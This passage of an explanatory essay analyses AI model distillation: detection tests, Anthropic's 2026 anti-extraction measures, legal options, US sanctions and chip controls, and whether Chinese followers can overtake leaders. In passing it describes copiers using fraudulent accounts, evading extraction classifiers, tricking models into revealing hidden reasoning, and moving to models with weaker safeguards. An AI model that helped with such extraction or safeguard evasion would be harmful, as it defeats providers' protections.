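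A student model trained on watermarked text can pick up the watermark's preference for certain words. In 2024, Tom Sander and colleagues at Meta showed that they could detect this even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. Watermarking has little effect on honest users, because the text reads normally. But rewriting the text weakens the pattern, and a watermark doesn't stop the copying. Like other similarities between models, finding the pattern in a follower's model would not prove that the follower had queried the leader.

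A leader that used no watermark can still test a suspect model. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster: A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, ask whether the suspect behaves more like models trained on the teacher's reasoning or like models trained without it. Their teacher was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and they built their suspects from Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. The test has five steps:

1. The leader finds requests in its logs that it believes came from the suspect's developer. Chen and Du used 500 questions from a public dataset to represent these.
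2. The tester trains 100 comparison models, all from the same starting model. Half learn to reproduce the teacher's reasoning, and the other half learn from reference answers that the teacher did not write.
3. For every question, the tester measures how probable each model considers the tokens in the teacher's reasoning. A model that trained on such text should find it less surprising.
4. The tester works out how much better the suspect's score on each question fits the distilled group than the independent group, expressed as a logarithm, and adds up the results for all 500 questions.
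5. The tester counts how many of the 50 independent models have a total at least as high as the suspect's. The p-value is (1 + that number) ÷ 51.

Scores need to be added up across questions because, on any one question, the two groups overlap so much that a distilled model outscores an independent one only about two-thirds of the time. A gap of 0.6 standard deviations between the groups' averages on each question would produce roughly that overlap. With that gap, if the questions are independent, the distilled models' totals would average +90 and the independent models' −90, with a standard deviation of 13, so the two groups would hardly ever overlap.

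Chen and Du report a true positive rate of 1.0 at a significance level of 0.02, which means that the test flagged every distilled suspect and should flag an independently trained model no more than about 2% of the time. The test flags a suspect only if its total is higher than those of all 50 independent comparison models, because the lowest p-value it can produce with 50 models is 1 ÷ 51, or just under 0.02.

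A test with a significance level of 0.02 can be wrong about far more than 2% of the models it flags. Suppose a leader tests 100 models, 5 of which are copies, and the test catches all 5. It would also flag about 2 of the 95 models that are not copies, so about 2 of the 7 flagged models would be false positives.

A perfect score in one small trial also doesn't show that the test would work on real companies' models. Chen and Du don't say how many suspects they tested. If there were ten, a test that catches only 74% of copies would have a one-in-twenty chance of catching them all. More importantly, they trained the suspects the same way as the comparison models, but a leader seldom knows how a rival trained its model. The 2% limit may not hold if an innocent developer used a different method.

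The models in the trial that hadn't copied the teacher were also unusually easy to clear, because they had trained only on reference answers. A real developer may have trained its model on reasoning from another of its own models, from human experts or from an open-weight model. Such a model might assign high probability to the teacher's reasoning simply because it has trained on a lot of similar reasoning. A more demanding trial would use several teachers and check whether the test identifies the right one.

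Chen and Du also tested suspect models trained on paraphrased reasoning. The test still flagged all of them at a looser significance level of 0.05, but their totals had moved towards those of the independent models. Cost is another obstacle. Fine-tuning 100 models is cheap when they have 3 billion parameters, but it would be very expensive with models as large as the suspects in a real dispute.

### The measures of autumn 2026

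Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports a fall of around 90 to 99% in harvested data, based on "early evidence". According to the Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic restricted the movement of reasoning data between accounts, introduced a two-stage classifier to block extraction attempts, and began to punish persistent offenders with bans, usage limits and charges for blocked requests. Clubic reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after a campaign began.

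Anthropic says the number of reasoning tokens extracted from Claude is now "10 to 100 times lower" than before. That figure doesn't include ordinary answers, which are also useful for training. KultureGeek points out that Anthropic did the measuring itself, that nobody has audited the result, and that copiers may have moved to other companies' models. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects, so the figure would fall if copiers switched to a new method that Anthropic didn't notice.

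Even a 99% reduction might leave a large campaign with a useful amount of data. At the length Lambert assumes for each exchange, the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. One percent of that is 15 to 38 billion tokens, compared with about 20 billion in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. The comparison is rough because many of Alibaba's tokens were probably not reasoning, but it suggests that the difference between a 90% and a 99% reduction matters a great deal. A much smaller reduction would leave a smaller campaign with too little data.

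Hindustan Times reports that the measures might cost Anthropic about 5–7% of its revenue. The Tribune and Clubic give no percentage but report that Anthropic has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. At $20 per million tokens, a trillion tokens would bring in $20 million, a small sum for a company that spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on computing. If the 5–7% estimate is right, Anthropic must also be losing a lot of other business, or turning away far more than a few trillion tokens.

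Anthropic cautions that the effect may not last. Copiers have had only a few weeks to respond to the new measures, and they have adapted before. The company can also change its defences quickly, so any one month's figure will be a poor guide to who is ahead a year later.

### Resold conversations and other teachers

A leader's defences apply only to requests that reach its own service. Anthropic reported in September that SenseTime had bought conversations with Claude from data vendors and trained on them. Intermediaries, such as apps and services that pass requests on to several models, had recorded their users' conversations and sold them. The users wanted the answers for their own work, so their requests contained little that a detector would flag. A defence that alters answers only for suspected copiers would have left these answers unchanged. Hidden reasoning would normally stay hidden,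 since an intermediary can record only what the service returns. A watermark could also survive the sale, but it would show only where the text came from, not who had sold it.

Followers can also choose the least protected model that is good enough. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to collect answers about cybersecurity from Fable but gave up when the safeguards made the results worse. Anthropic says Z.ai's staff then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because they considered those models' safeguards weaker. One company's defences may therefore mostly send copiers to its competitors. Anthropic has called for developers and the cloud companies that host their models to work together on the problem.

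Anyone can run an open-weight teacher on their own chips, so no leader can monitor its use. A follower that runs one gets the full reasoning and every token's probability, and faces no detector or altered answers. Such a teacher is often good enough. The OpenThoughts project's student, trained on an open-weight model's answers, easily beat DeepSeek's student of the same size.

But an open-weight teacher can pass on only the abilities it already has, and the best open-weight models are several months behind the best closed ones. Many of them also come from the followers that leaders most want to stop. DeepSeek and Moonshot would gain little from copying each other's models if those are no better than their own. Leaders' defences could therefore slow the most advanced followers more than the rest, for whom even older open-weight models are stronger than anything they have built.

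## Can law, sanctions or restricted release slow followers?

Distillation itself is generally lawful. University researchers distil commercial models with little objection from the owners. To stop a follower in court, a leader has to show that the follower broke a contract, infringed a copyright, took a trade secret or accessed a computer without permission.

### Contract, copyright, secrets and computer access

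The usual claim is breach of contract. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, said that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all believed the campaigns they had detected violated their terms of service, because the aim was to train competing models. Helen Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023.

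If a customer breaches the provider's terms, the provider can close the account and sue for damages. Damages are hard to prove, because nobody can say how much the follower gained or how many sales the leader lost. The provider also has to find the party that accepted its terms. In February, Anthropic counted more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and commercial resellers ran large networks of them. A developer that buys recorded conversations from a data vendor, as Anthropic says SenseTime did, may never have accepted the terms.

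An American court might also refuse to enforce a ban on reusing the text. In 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed X Corp's contract claims against Bright Data, which had copied public posts from X's website. The judge found that X, which did not own its users' posts, could not use a contract to get the control over copying that copyright law gives owners.

Providers have rarely tried to enforce these terms. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Nathan Lambert recalls only one prominent case before the Chinese campaigns in which a provider restricted a company's accounts to enforce them.

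Copyright is the weakest of the four claims. American law requires a human author, so text that a model writes without a person's creative contribution has no copyright. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms also give the customer whatever rights exist in the answers. In any case, copyright protects wording and not methods, so it does not cover what a student model learns about solving equations. Chinese law may protect AI-generated work more readily, but without giving the rights to the companies that make the models. In 2023, the Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in an AI-generated image and gave it to the user who had written the prompts.

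Reasoning traces that a provider hides might count as secret, so a trade-secret claim is more promising for them than for answers sold to millions of customers. The owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep the information secret, and the other side must have used improper means, such as misrepresentation. Reverse engineering a product bought honestly is not improper. Toner thinks that recreating a competitor's training data through distillation could support such a claim.

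One precedent helps leaders. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that using a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes from a website could amount to misappropriation of the database behind them, even though anyone could get the quotes there one at a time. No court has applied this reasoning to a language model, and Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) calls the status of extracted outputs a novel question.

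The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids access to a computer without authorisation. In 2021, the Supreme Court ruled in *Van Buren v. United States* that people who are entitled to see information do not break this law by using it for a forbidden purpose. The law therefore probably does not cover a customer with a valid account who trains a model on the answers. Someone who invents an identity to get around a ban is easier to prosecute, and Just Security suggests that this law may fit the campaigns better than trade-secret law. But American prosecutors can seldom arrest people in China. Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies asked Congress in 2025 to criminalise intentional distillation that breaches a provider's terms, but prosecutors would have the same difficulty arresting people under the new law.

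A civil judgment has little effect unless the follower has money or customers in a country whose courts will enforce it, and Chinese courts rarely enforce American judgments. To win one, the leader would also have to show how it linked the accounts to the follower, and that evidence would help other copiers avoid detection. Legal claims are therefore more useful against American and European competitors, which have assets in countries where a judgment can be enforced.

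### The objection that leaders copied first

American developers trained their models on books, articles and websites, often without permission and sometimes against the websites' terms. After Anthropic's February disclosure, Elon Musk, who owns the competing developer xAI, called the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology. He first replied that AI companies generally distil one another, then said that xAI had "partly" done so.

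Just Security replies that the Chinese companies used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around access restrictions, and that authors can sue American developers in American courts. It adds that the US government has its own interest in keeping these capabilities from the Chinese military, regardless of what American companies did.

The point about fraud is sound, but it applies only to false accounts, not to a follower that paid for answers under its own name. Authors have gone to court, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books. But the judge in that case had already ruled that training on books the company had bought was fair use. If a developer may train on a copyrighted book without the author's consent, a leader will find it hard to argue that nobody may train on text that has no copyright. The security argument does not depend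 on who behaved better, but it does not justify restricting distillation by companies in friendly countries.

### Washington's measures

On 22 April 2026, Toner testified at a Senate hearing called "Stealth Stealing". She said there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling American models, but that this was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they could follow so quickly. She warned against measures aimed only at distillation because they could make American services harder to buy or draw staff away from detecting Chinese cyberattacks. She preferred measures that also protect against theft by hackers and employees, and more intelligence work to learn whether Chinese developers coordinate their campaigns.

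The next day, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, that accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), the memorandum committed the administration to sharing information with American developers, helping them coordinate, developing best practices with them, and exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable. On 24 April, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments and sent a formal message to Beijing. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations "pure slander".

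In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) thought these commitments reasonable but too weak to stop Chinese developers, and compared them to measures that had failed to stop 20 years of intellectual property theft. He was most disappointed that the memorandum did not mention restrictions on chip exports, and suspected that the White House wanted to avoid a quarrel before President Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping in May. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) likewise called for further policy on the link between distillation and access to chips.

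Competition law made one of the commitments harder to keep. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already exchange some information about distillation, but their lawyers advise them to limit it in case regulators treat it as collusion. Toner wanted the Justice Department to state that developers may cooperate on defences against distillation. The department and the Federal Trade Commission gave a similar assurance about cybersecurity information in 2014, and Congress wrote it into law the following year. A statement on distillation would take little effort and would make it harder for copiers to move from one provider to another.

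The threat of sanctions grew in July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Fedasiuk (2026) wrote in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that the release had compressed a year's worth of unresolved policy debate into a single news cycle. On 8 September, the NSA, FBI and CISA issued a joint advisory that named six Chinese companies but carried no penalties. The advisory put the government's own accusations on record. Until then, the public had to rely mostly on the developers' disclosures.

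The Commerce Department can put a foreign company on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, if specific facts give it reasonable cause to believe that the company threatens American security or foreign policy. American suppliers then need a licence to sell that company controlled goods. Just Security proposes starting with this listing and escalating only if the companies continue. Next, a presidential order would bar American cloud providers from renting them training compute, and the government would sanction the individuals and resellers involved. As a last step, it would freeze the developers' own assets and threaten foreign companies that help them.

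The department added Z.ai, one of the companies in the advisory, to the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise the Chinese military. The listing may have made chips scarcer and more expensive for Z.ai, but it did not stop the company from releasing GLM-5.2 or, according to the advisory, from distilling American models.

### Proposed laws

The main bill on distillation is Representative Bill Huizenga's Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. It would require the government to identify the companies responsible and then consider sanctions against them, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. The government would have 180 days to name these companies and the networks that supply them with false accounts, and would publish a list. The president could then freeze their assets but would not have to. Just Security defends this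 discretion because it gives the president something to offer in return for a change of conduct.

The assessment may be more valuable than the penalties because it would examine what role distillation plays in each company's development, which no public evidence has yet established.

Other bills deal with technical standards, Chinese models and chips. MeriTalk describes the two from October in *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* and *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) cover the chip bills in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

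| Bill | Main effect | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) | Public list of companies that distil American models without permission; optional sanctions | House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April |
| China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670) | No Chinese open-weight models on government devices | In committee since 1 October |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Voluntary standards for detecting and preventing distillation | In committee since 22 October |
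| AI OVERWATCH Act (H.R. 6875) | Permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China or renting them to Chinese companies | Under discussion in November for the annual defence bill |

In mid-November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) still urged Congress to pass the distillation bill and the government to put the accused developers on the Entity List. In spring, supporters had hoped to attach the bill to the defence bill, but Lau and colleagues name only chip bills as candidates for attachment. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January has to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, and they have promised to investigate chip exports.

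### Who else the rules would affect

Lambert thinks broad rules against distillation would hurt American researchers more than Chinese companies. He fears that treating distillation itself as theft would create legal risks for the universities and small companies that use it every day, while Chinese developers would carry on regardless. He objects to the phrase "distillation attack" because, in his view, the offence is deceiving the provider or tricking a model into revealing hidden reasoning, which he would call abuse or jailbreaking.

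He also shows that such a rule would be hard to apply. Suppose a developer buys answers from GPT to train a small model that converts PDF files into clean text. The developer uses it to convert many documents, then trains a third model on them from scratch. People wrote the documents that the third model learned from, but GPT helped to prepare them. A law against distilled models would have to specify whether this one counts.

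The same problem arises when Western developers train on Chinese models. According to Lambert, Nvidia distilled its latest Nemotron models largely from Chinese open-weight ones, and the Olmo team used a mixture of open and closed teacher models. The licences of many open-weight models allow this. But if a Chinese model was trained on Claude's outputs, an American model distilled from it may inherit some of Claude's abilities, even though its developer never used Anthropic's service. Lambert also points out that as open models improve, it becomes harder to tell whether a Chinese developer distilled Claude or an open model.

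Companies outside AI research depend on these models too. Two House committees spent seven months investigating their use, and Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* summarises the results. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, DoorDash has approved several Chinese model families, and Anysphere based the main model in its programming tool, Cursor, on a Moonshot model. The committees' chairmen want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, but they found that America has no equally good open-weight alternative at the same price.

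Sanctions on the Chinese developers could affect these users even without a ban. If a developer's assets were frozen, it would be unclear whether American companies could legally keep using its model under the licence. Lambert expects that replacing the Chinese models would take at least six months, during which many researchers would move to closed services or other subjects. Lambert has a stake in the matter, but Just Security, which favours sanctions, acknowledges the legal uncertainty and recommends exemptions and transition periods.

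A narrower law could forbid using false identities to collect a model's outputs, or knowingly buying outputs collected that way. It would cover most of what Anthropic complains about without restricting ordinary distillation.

### What chip controls limit

Unlike a ban on distillation, chip controls restrict a follower's own training. The United States has limited sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies responded by renting such chips in other countries, mostly in Southeast Asia. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented capacity could make up a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

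On 16 November, the Commerce Department announced a rule restricting remote access to advanced chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than a set amount of compute to a company based in China or certain other countries. The rule also covers chips already installed if the data centre later starts renting them out in this way. Most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence.

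The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second and so counts for 15,832 units. The limit is therefore

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

DeepSeek needed 2.788 million chip-hours to train V3, on chips that calculate about as fast as an H100. With 758 of these chips, training would take about five months. DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter model on about 4 billion tokens of R1's answers. One pass through those tokens takes about 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which the same 758 chips could do in about an hour at the speed DeepSeek achieved with V3.

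Chip controls can seriously delay pre-training and reinforcement learning, but they do almost nothing to prevent a follower from fine-tuning on answers from a leader's model. They also don't stop a follower from reading papers, hiring staff or learning from an announcement that something is possible. A shortage of chips makes fine-tuning on a leader's answers more attractive.

The loss of rented chips may matter less for China as a whole than for particular companies. Suppose again that followers and leaders use equally good methods, and that the leader's effective compute grows fortyfold a year. Losing a quarter of its compute would then lengthen a follower's lag by

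12 × ln(4 ÷ 3) ÷ ln 40 ≈ 0.9 months

A company that lost three-quarters would fall another four and a half months behind. Moonshot, which prefers overseas providers, is more exposed than a company with its own chips in China.

Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls. It says much of the improvement in Chinese models came from American models, so people are wrong to take that improvement as evidence that the controls have failed. It adds that large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips. This second point is only partly right, because fine-tuning takes little compute, though turning the result into a competitive model still requires pre-training and reinforcement learning.

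Critics cite the same progress as evidence against the controls. They argue that if companies short of chips can stay within months of the leaders, the controls have cost American chipmakers sales and shielded Chinese chipmakers from American competition without securing much of a lead.

The evidence so far is inconclusive, because Chinese developers have had more advanced chips than the rules were meant to allow. An American official said in February that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, Nvidia's fastest. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, has made similar claims about DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group. The US government has also changed its policy several times. By May it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues, although none had shipped. Nvidia has since halted deliveries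 of its H200 to China.

The evidence that the controls hurt followers comes from delays. Uren reports that DeepSeek released V4 late because it had tried and failed to train it on Huawei's chips. A Chinese technology blogger attributed the model's lack of image processing to shortages of computing power and cash. If stricter enforcement after November leads to more such delays, they will be better evidence for the controls than the accusations of distillation are.

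The November rule also removed a control on exporting the parameters of the most advanced closed models, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes. The control was part of a Biden-era regulation that the government had never enforced, so removing it makes little practical difference.

### The Shenzhen meeting and China's threat

Trump met Xi on 19 November, the day the chip rule took effect, while in Shenzhen for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. They did not resolve the dispute over chips. According to the Chinese account in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, the two governments promised to draw up an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and to cooperate more on AI and drug control. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that,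 according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the leaders also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

Earlier that week, China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures against the new rule if the two sides could not reach a solution. The most obvious countermeasure is to restrict exports of raw materials. China had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and the suspension was due to expire in late November. It could also restrict rare earths again, which would hurt the United States because it has almost no capacity of its own to separate the heavy ones.

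China has reasons not to impose new controls on rare earths. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told NDTV that such controls would destroy a trade truce that Beijing worked hard to get. The truce runs until 10 January 2027, and Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. As long as both governments want to preserve the truce, Washington is more likely to tighten rules on chips and data centres than to freeze the assets of China's best-known AI companies.

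### Keeping a model from the public

The surest way for a leader to protect a model's outputs is not to sell them to the public, because a follower without an account cannot collect them. This doesn't require courts, foreign governments or software that distinguishes copiers from customers. Anthropic withheld its Mythos models from public sale, mainly because of what they could do in cyberattacks. It reports no distillation attempts against them, though it can count only the attempts it notices.

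It is expensive, though. Suppose that a publicly available model would earn $100 million a month until a follower matched it, and $60 million a month afterwards because the follower charged less. With the leader's answers the follower needs four and a half months, and without them nine, in line with the estimates that losing distillation would roughly double the lag. Over nine months, a public release earns

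4.5 × $100 million + 4.5 × $60 million = $720 million

To earn as much from selected customers alone, the leader would need $80 million a month from them, or 80% of what the public would pay at first. Even if the follower's model ended all of the leader's sales, the selected customers would have to bring in 50%. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the value of the chips that the leader could use for research if it served fewer people. Still, they suggest that fear of copying would rarely be a sufficient commercial reason to restrict a model. The case for restriction is stronger when the model is also dangerous, or when the leader wants it mainly for its own research.

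A restricted model also loses users, whose requests and complaints would have helped improve it. Some of those users may build their products on a competitor's model, as Anysphere did with Moonshot's. And the protection lasts only until another leader sells an equally good model, because followers can switch to that one.

Theft is also possible. Toner describes a hacker who got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 and took details of its technology, and a Google employee convicted in January 2026 of taking confidential files, many of them about the company's AI chips. In April, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers. Restricting public access to a model does not prevent the theft of its parameters, which would give a follower far more than distillation could.

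Restricted release also doesn't hide the achievement if the leader announces the model. Convincing test results show followers that the goal is attainable, even if they never use the model, and in the example of ten possible approaches, that knowledge accounted for most of the saving. To withhold it, a leader would have to keep the model's existence secret, which would make the model very hard to sell.

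## Can a follower overtake, and does copying discourage discovery?

A follower that only copies runs out of things to copy when it catches up. Training on a leader's answers gives the follower's model abilities that the leader's released models already have, and papers describe methods that already work. The follower can still pass the leader in some respects. It could train one student on the best available model for each subject and get a better all-round model than any of the teachers, much as Xiaomi did with its own specialist models. It could then improve the student with reinforcement learning, but it would have to do and pay for that research itself. To pass the leader in most subjects, a follower needs better methods of its own, more compute, or a leader that slows down.

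### The water-skier and the boat

According to Hindustan Times, some experts now compare Chinese developers to a water-skier, who may at times go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. They expect these developers to speed up or slow down with the American companies in front. The comparison describes training on another model's outputs well, but it describes the companies less well because a skier has no engine, while DeepSeek and Moonshot have their own chips, researchers and methods.

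ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly gave his AI division, Seed, a similar warning in July. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, a newsletter article on Chinese AI, translates a paraphrase of his remarks by the Chinese outlet LatePost. In the paraphrase, Zhang says distillation only reproduces what Claude can already do and will "at best, allow us to continually close the gap", while truly surpassing the leader would be difficult. Reuters' *ByteDance founder tells staff to avoid AI distillation, The Paper reports* relays a second account, in which he asks the team to sacrifice some short-term gains for long-term goals.

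Both accounts are second-hand, and ByteDance may have had other motives. The Information reported that it wanted to avoid angering the White House. AI Under Heaven adds that ByteDance had banned distilling closed models since 2023, so the July instruction may have changed less than the coverage suggested. ByteDance also earns enough from its other businesses to offer weaker models for a while, which an independent developer such as Moonshot could not easily do.

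Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek had made much the same point in a 2024 interview, saying that without more original work China would "forever be a follower". The newsletter compares this danger to what happened to the Soviet chip industry, which, according to Chris Miller's book *Chip War*, fell permanently behind because officials ordered engineers to copy American chips exactly. Japanese companies also began with American semiconductor technology, much of it licensed, but they improved the manufacturing themselves and by the mid-1980s sold more memory chips than American companies did. This history therefore supports Zhang's warning only for companies that copy and do little else.

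### A tenfold gap in compute

Epoch AI asks whether a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute can compete at the frontier. The gap is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Such a developer can invent better methods faster than the leaders, copy the leaders' methods, or train on their models' outputs. Epoch AI argues that only invention could take it past the leaders, although copying methods or training on outputs could bring it close enough to overtake them with a smaller discovery.

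Small developers have some advantages as inventors. A shortage of chips forces them to look for efficient methods, and a risky idea wastes less money if it fails in a small training run than in a huge one. But testing ideas takes compute, especially testing whether they still work at a large scale, and leaders can pay more for researchers. Epoch AI thinks leaders are more likely to be the faster inventors. It also expects followers to gain little ground by copying, because leaders can copy them too.

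That leaves training on outputs, which Epoch AI guesses would narrow the gap "several times". Suppose this means a saving of 3 to 5 times that the leader cannot also use. The remaining gap is then

10 ÷ 5 = 2 to 10 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3

If the leader's effective compute grows fortyfold a year, as in the earlier illustration, a tenfold gap puts the follower seven and a half months behind, while a gap of 2 to 3.3 times puts it two to four months behind. Copying that narrowed the gap this much would remove roughly 50–70% of the lag, but the follower would still need methods two to three times as efficient as the leader's to catch up.

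The estimate of how much copying saves is the least certain number in this argument. If the saving were tenfold, copying alone would close the gap. It may be even larger for some subjects, since DeepSeek's student models matched ordinary models on the MATH benchmark with at least a hundred times less pre-training. A follower can therefore plausibly overtake in one area while trailing overall. Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat every American model at web design in July, and scaling01 rates it level with Claude Fable 5 at writing fast low-level programs for AI chips. Developers use such programs in their own experiments, so a lead there could also speed up research.

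A large discovery could also put a follower ahead. If a follower alone made a discovery worth a factor of 10, it would turn a remaining disadvantage of 2 to 3.3 into an advantage of 3 to 5. New reinforcement-learning techniques saved OpenAI about a factor of 10 in pre-training, and Epoch AI does not rule out such a breakthrough. The advantage would last until the leader adopted the method. DeepSeek took a little over four months to follow o1 with R1, and a leader with more compute and a published description might need less time. The follower would then be behind again, unless it had used those months to raise money and buy chips.

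The gap in compute is not fixed either. MiniMax and Z.ai are small companies, and a follower such as ByteDance can spend far more. Still, Hindustan Times reports that each of America's technology giants has a larger stock of advanced chips than all its Chinese competitors combined. Epoch AI expects the gap between American and Chinese models to narrow little over the next two or three years, because of export controls and slow growth in Chinese chip production. It is much less certain about what happens later. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the gap between Chinese and American AI may be widening.

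Trends in test scores give different answers depending on the index. In July, scaling01 fitted trends to several companies' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic had been gaining 25 points a year, Z.ai 16.2, OpenAI 14.3 and Moonshot 13.8, and the Chinese and American trends never crossed. Anthropic's figure depends on an estimated score for Mythos Preview and falls to 18.1 without it. On the Artificial Analysis index, the same method projected that Chinese models would pass American ones in late 2027. The evidence so far is against that forecast, since the best Chinese model was 18 points behind in late November, although Artificial Analysis had changed its method by then.

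### The same lag can mean a larger lead

A follower can stay the same number of months behind while the difference in ability grows. The gap in points is

gap = leader's points per year × lag in months ÷ 12

A four-month lag is 5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index if progress is 15 points a year, and 15 points if progress is 45 points a year. The table shows these gaps as benchmark scores, calculated with the index's formula for a benchmark with a slope of 0.2 on which the follower scores 50%. The middle row uses scaling01's estimate of Anthropic's recent pace.

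| Leader's points per year | Gap at a four-month lag | Leader's score where the follower scores 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 points | 73% |
| 25 | 8.3 points | 84% |
| 45 | 15 points | 95% |

The same effect appears in the length of the programming tasks that models can complete. According to scaling01, this length doubles about every four months, so a follower four months behind can do tasks half as long as the leader can. If progress were three times as fast, the length would double three times in those four months, and the follower's tasks would be an eighth as long. The lag in months is the better measure of how long a dangerous ability stays in few hands, but the difference in ability matters more in contests that the better model wins, such as cyber attack and defence.

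Epoch AI suggests that progress could speed up for leaders in particular because they can run more copies of the best models to help with their research. This could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in compute stayed the same. In April, Epoch AI thought these gains were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. Leaders can also use a new model in their research before anyone else has access to it, as Anthropic could with Mythos Preview. Some Chinese researchers told Hindustan Times that models able to build their own successors may need sophisticated infrastructure that companies relying on distillation will lack.

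### Arrow's argument about incentives

If followers can copy so much, leaders may have too little reason to discover anything. The economist Kenneth Arrow gave the standard version of this argument in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Knowledge is expensive to produce but cheap to reproduce. It is also hard to sell, because buyers cannot judge an idea's value until they know the idea, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. An inventor therefore collects only part of an invention's value, and Arrow concluded that private companies would invest less in research than would be best for society.

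A small example shows why the lag matters here. Suppose that a discovery costs $4 billion and stays useful for a year. It earns the leader $600 million a month until a follower matches it, and $100 million a month afterwards. With a lag of nine months, the leader earns

9 × $600 million + 3 × $100 million = $5.7 billion

and makes a profit. With a lag of four and a half months, it earns $3.45 billion and loses money, even if customers gain far more than $4 billion from the discovery. These numbers are invented, but on these assumptions a company that expected followers to halve their lag would not start the project.

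The accounts of Anthropic, one of the leaders, show no such retreat. *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (Financial Express, 2026) gives the company's revenue as $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, its spending on computing almost quadrupled to $8.95 billion but fell from 201% to 55% of revenue (The Indian Express, *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks*, 2026). Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million on sales of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 (Alba, Torrence and Day, *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue*, 2026), the same quarter in which, by Anthropic's count, Alibaba was collecting Claude's answers on a huge scale.

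TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter. Followers have been roughly six months behind, so Anthropic seems to collect much of a model's income before they match it. But customers also leave old Claude models when Anthropic offers them a better one, which could also explain the figure.

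Older capabilities quickly become cheap. The research company Morningstar calculates that the price of processing the same amount of text at the same level of performance fell from $17 to 50 cents between the end of 2024 and autumn 2026. On Vercel, a platform that passes developers' requests to many models, open models' share of the text rose from 13% in April to more than half in August, but Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the spending. Customers evidently pay a high premium for the newest models. This gives a leader a strong reason to keep discovering, since its income would fall quickly if it stopped. In a 2005 study of British industry, Philippe Aghion and colleagues found a similar effect. Competition encouraged innovation among companies close to one another in technology, but discouraged it among those far behind.

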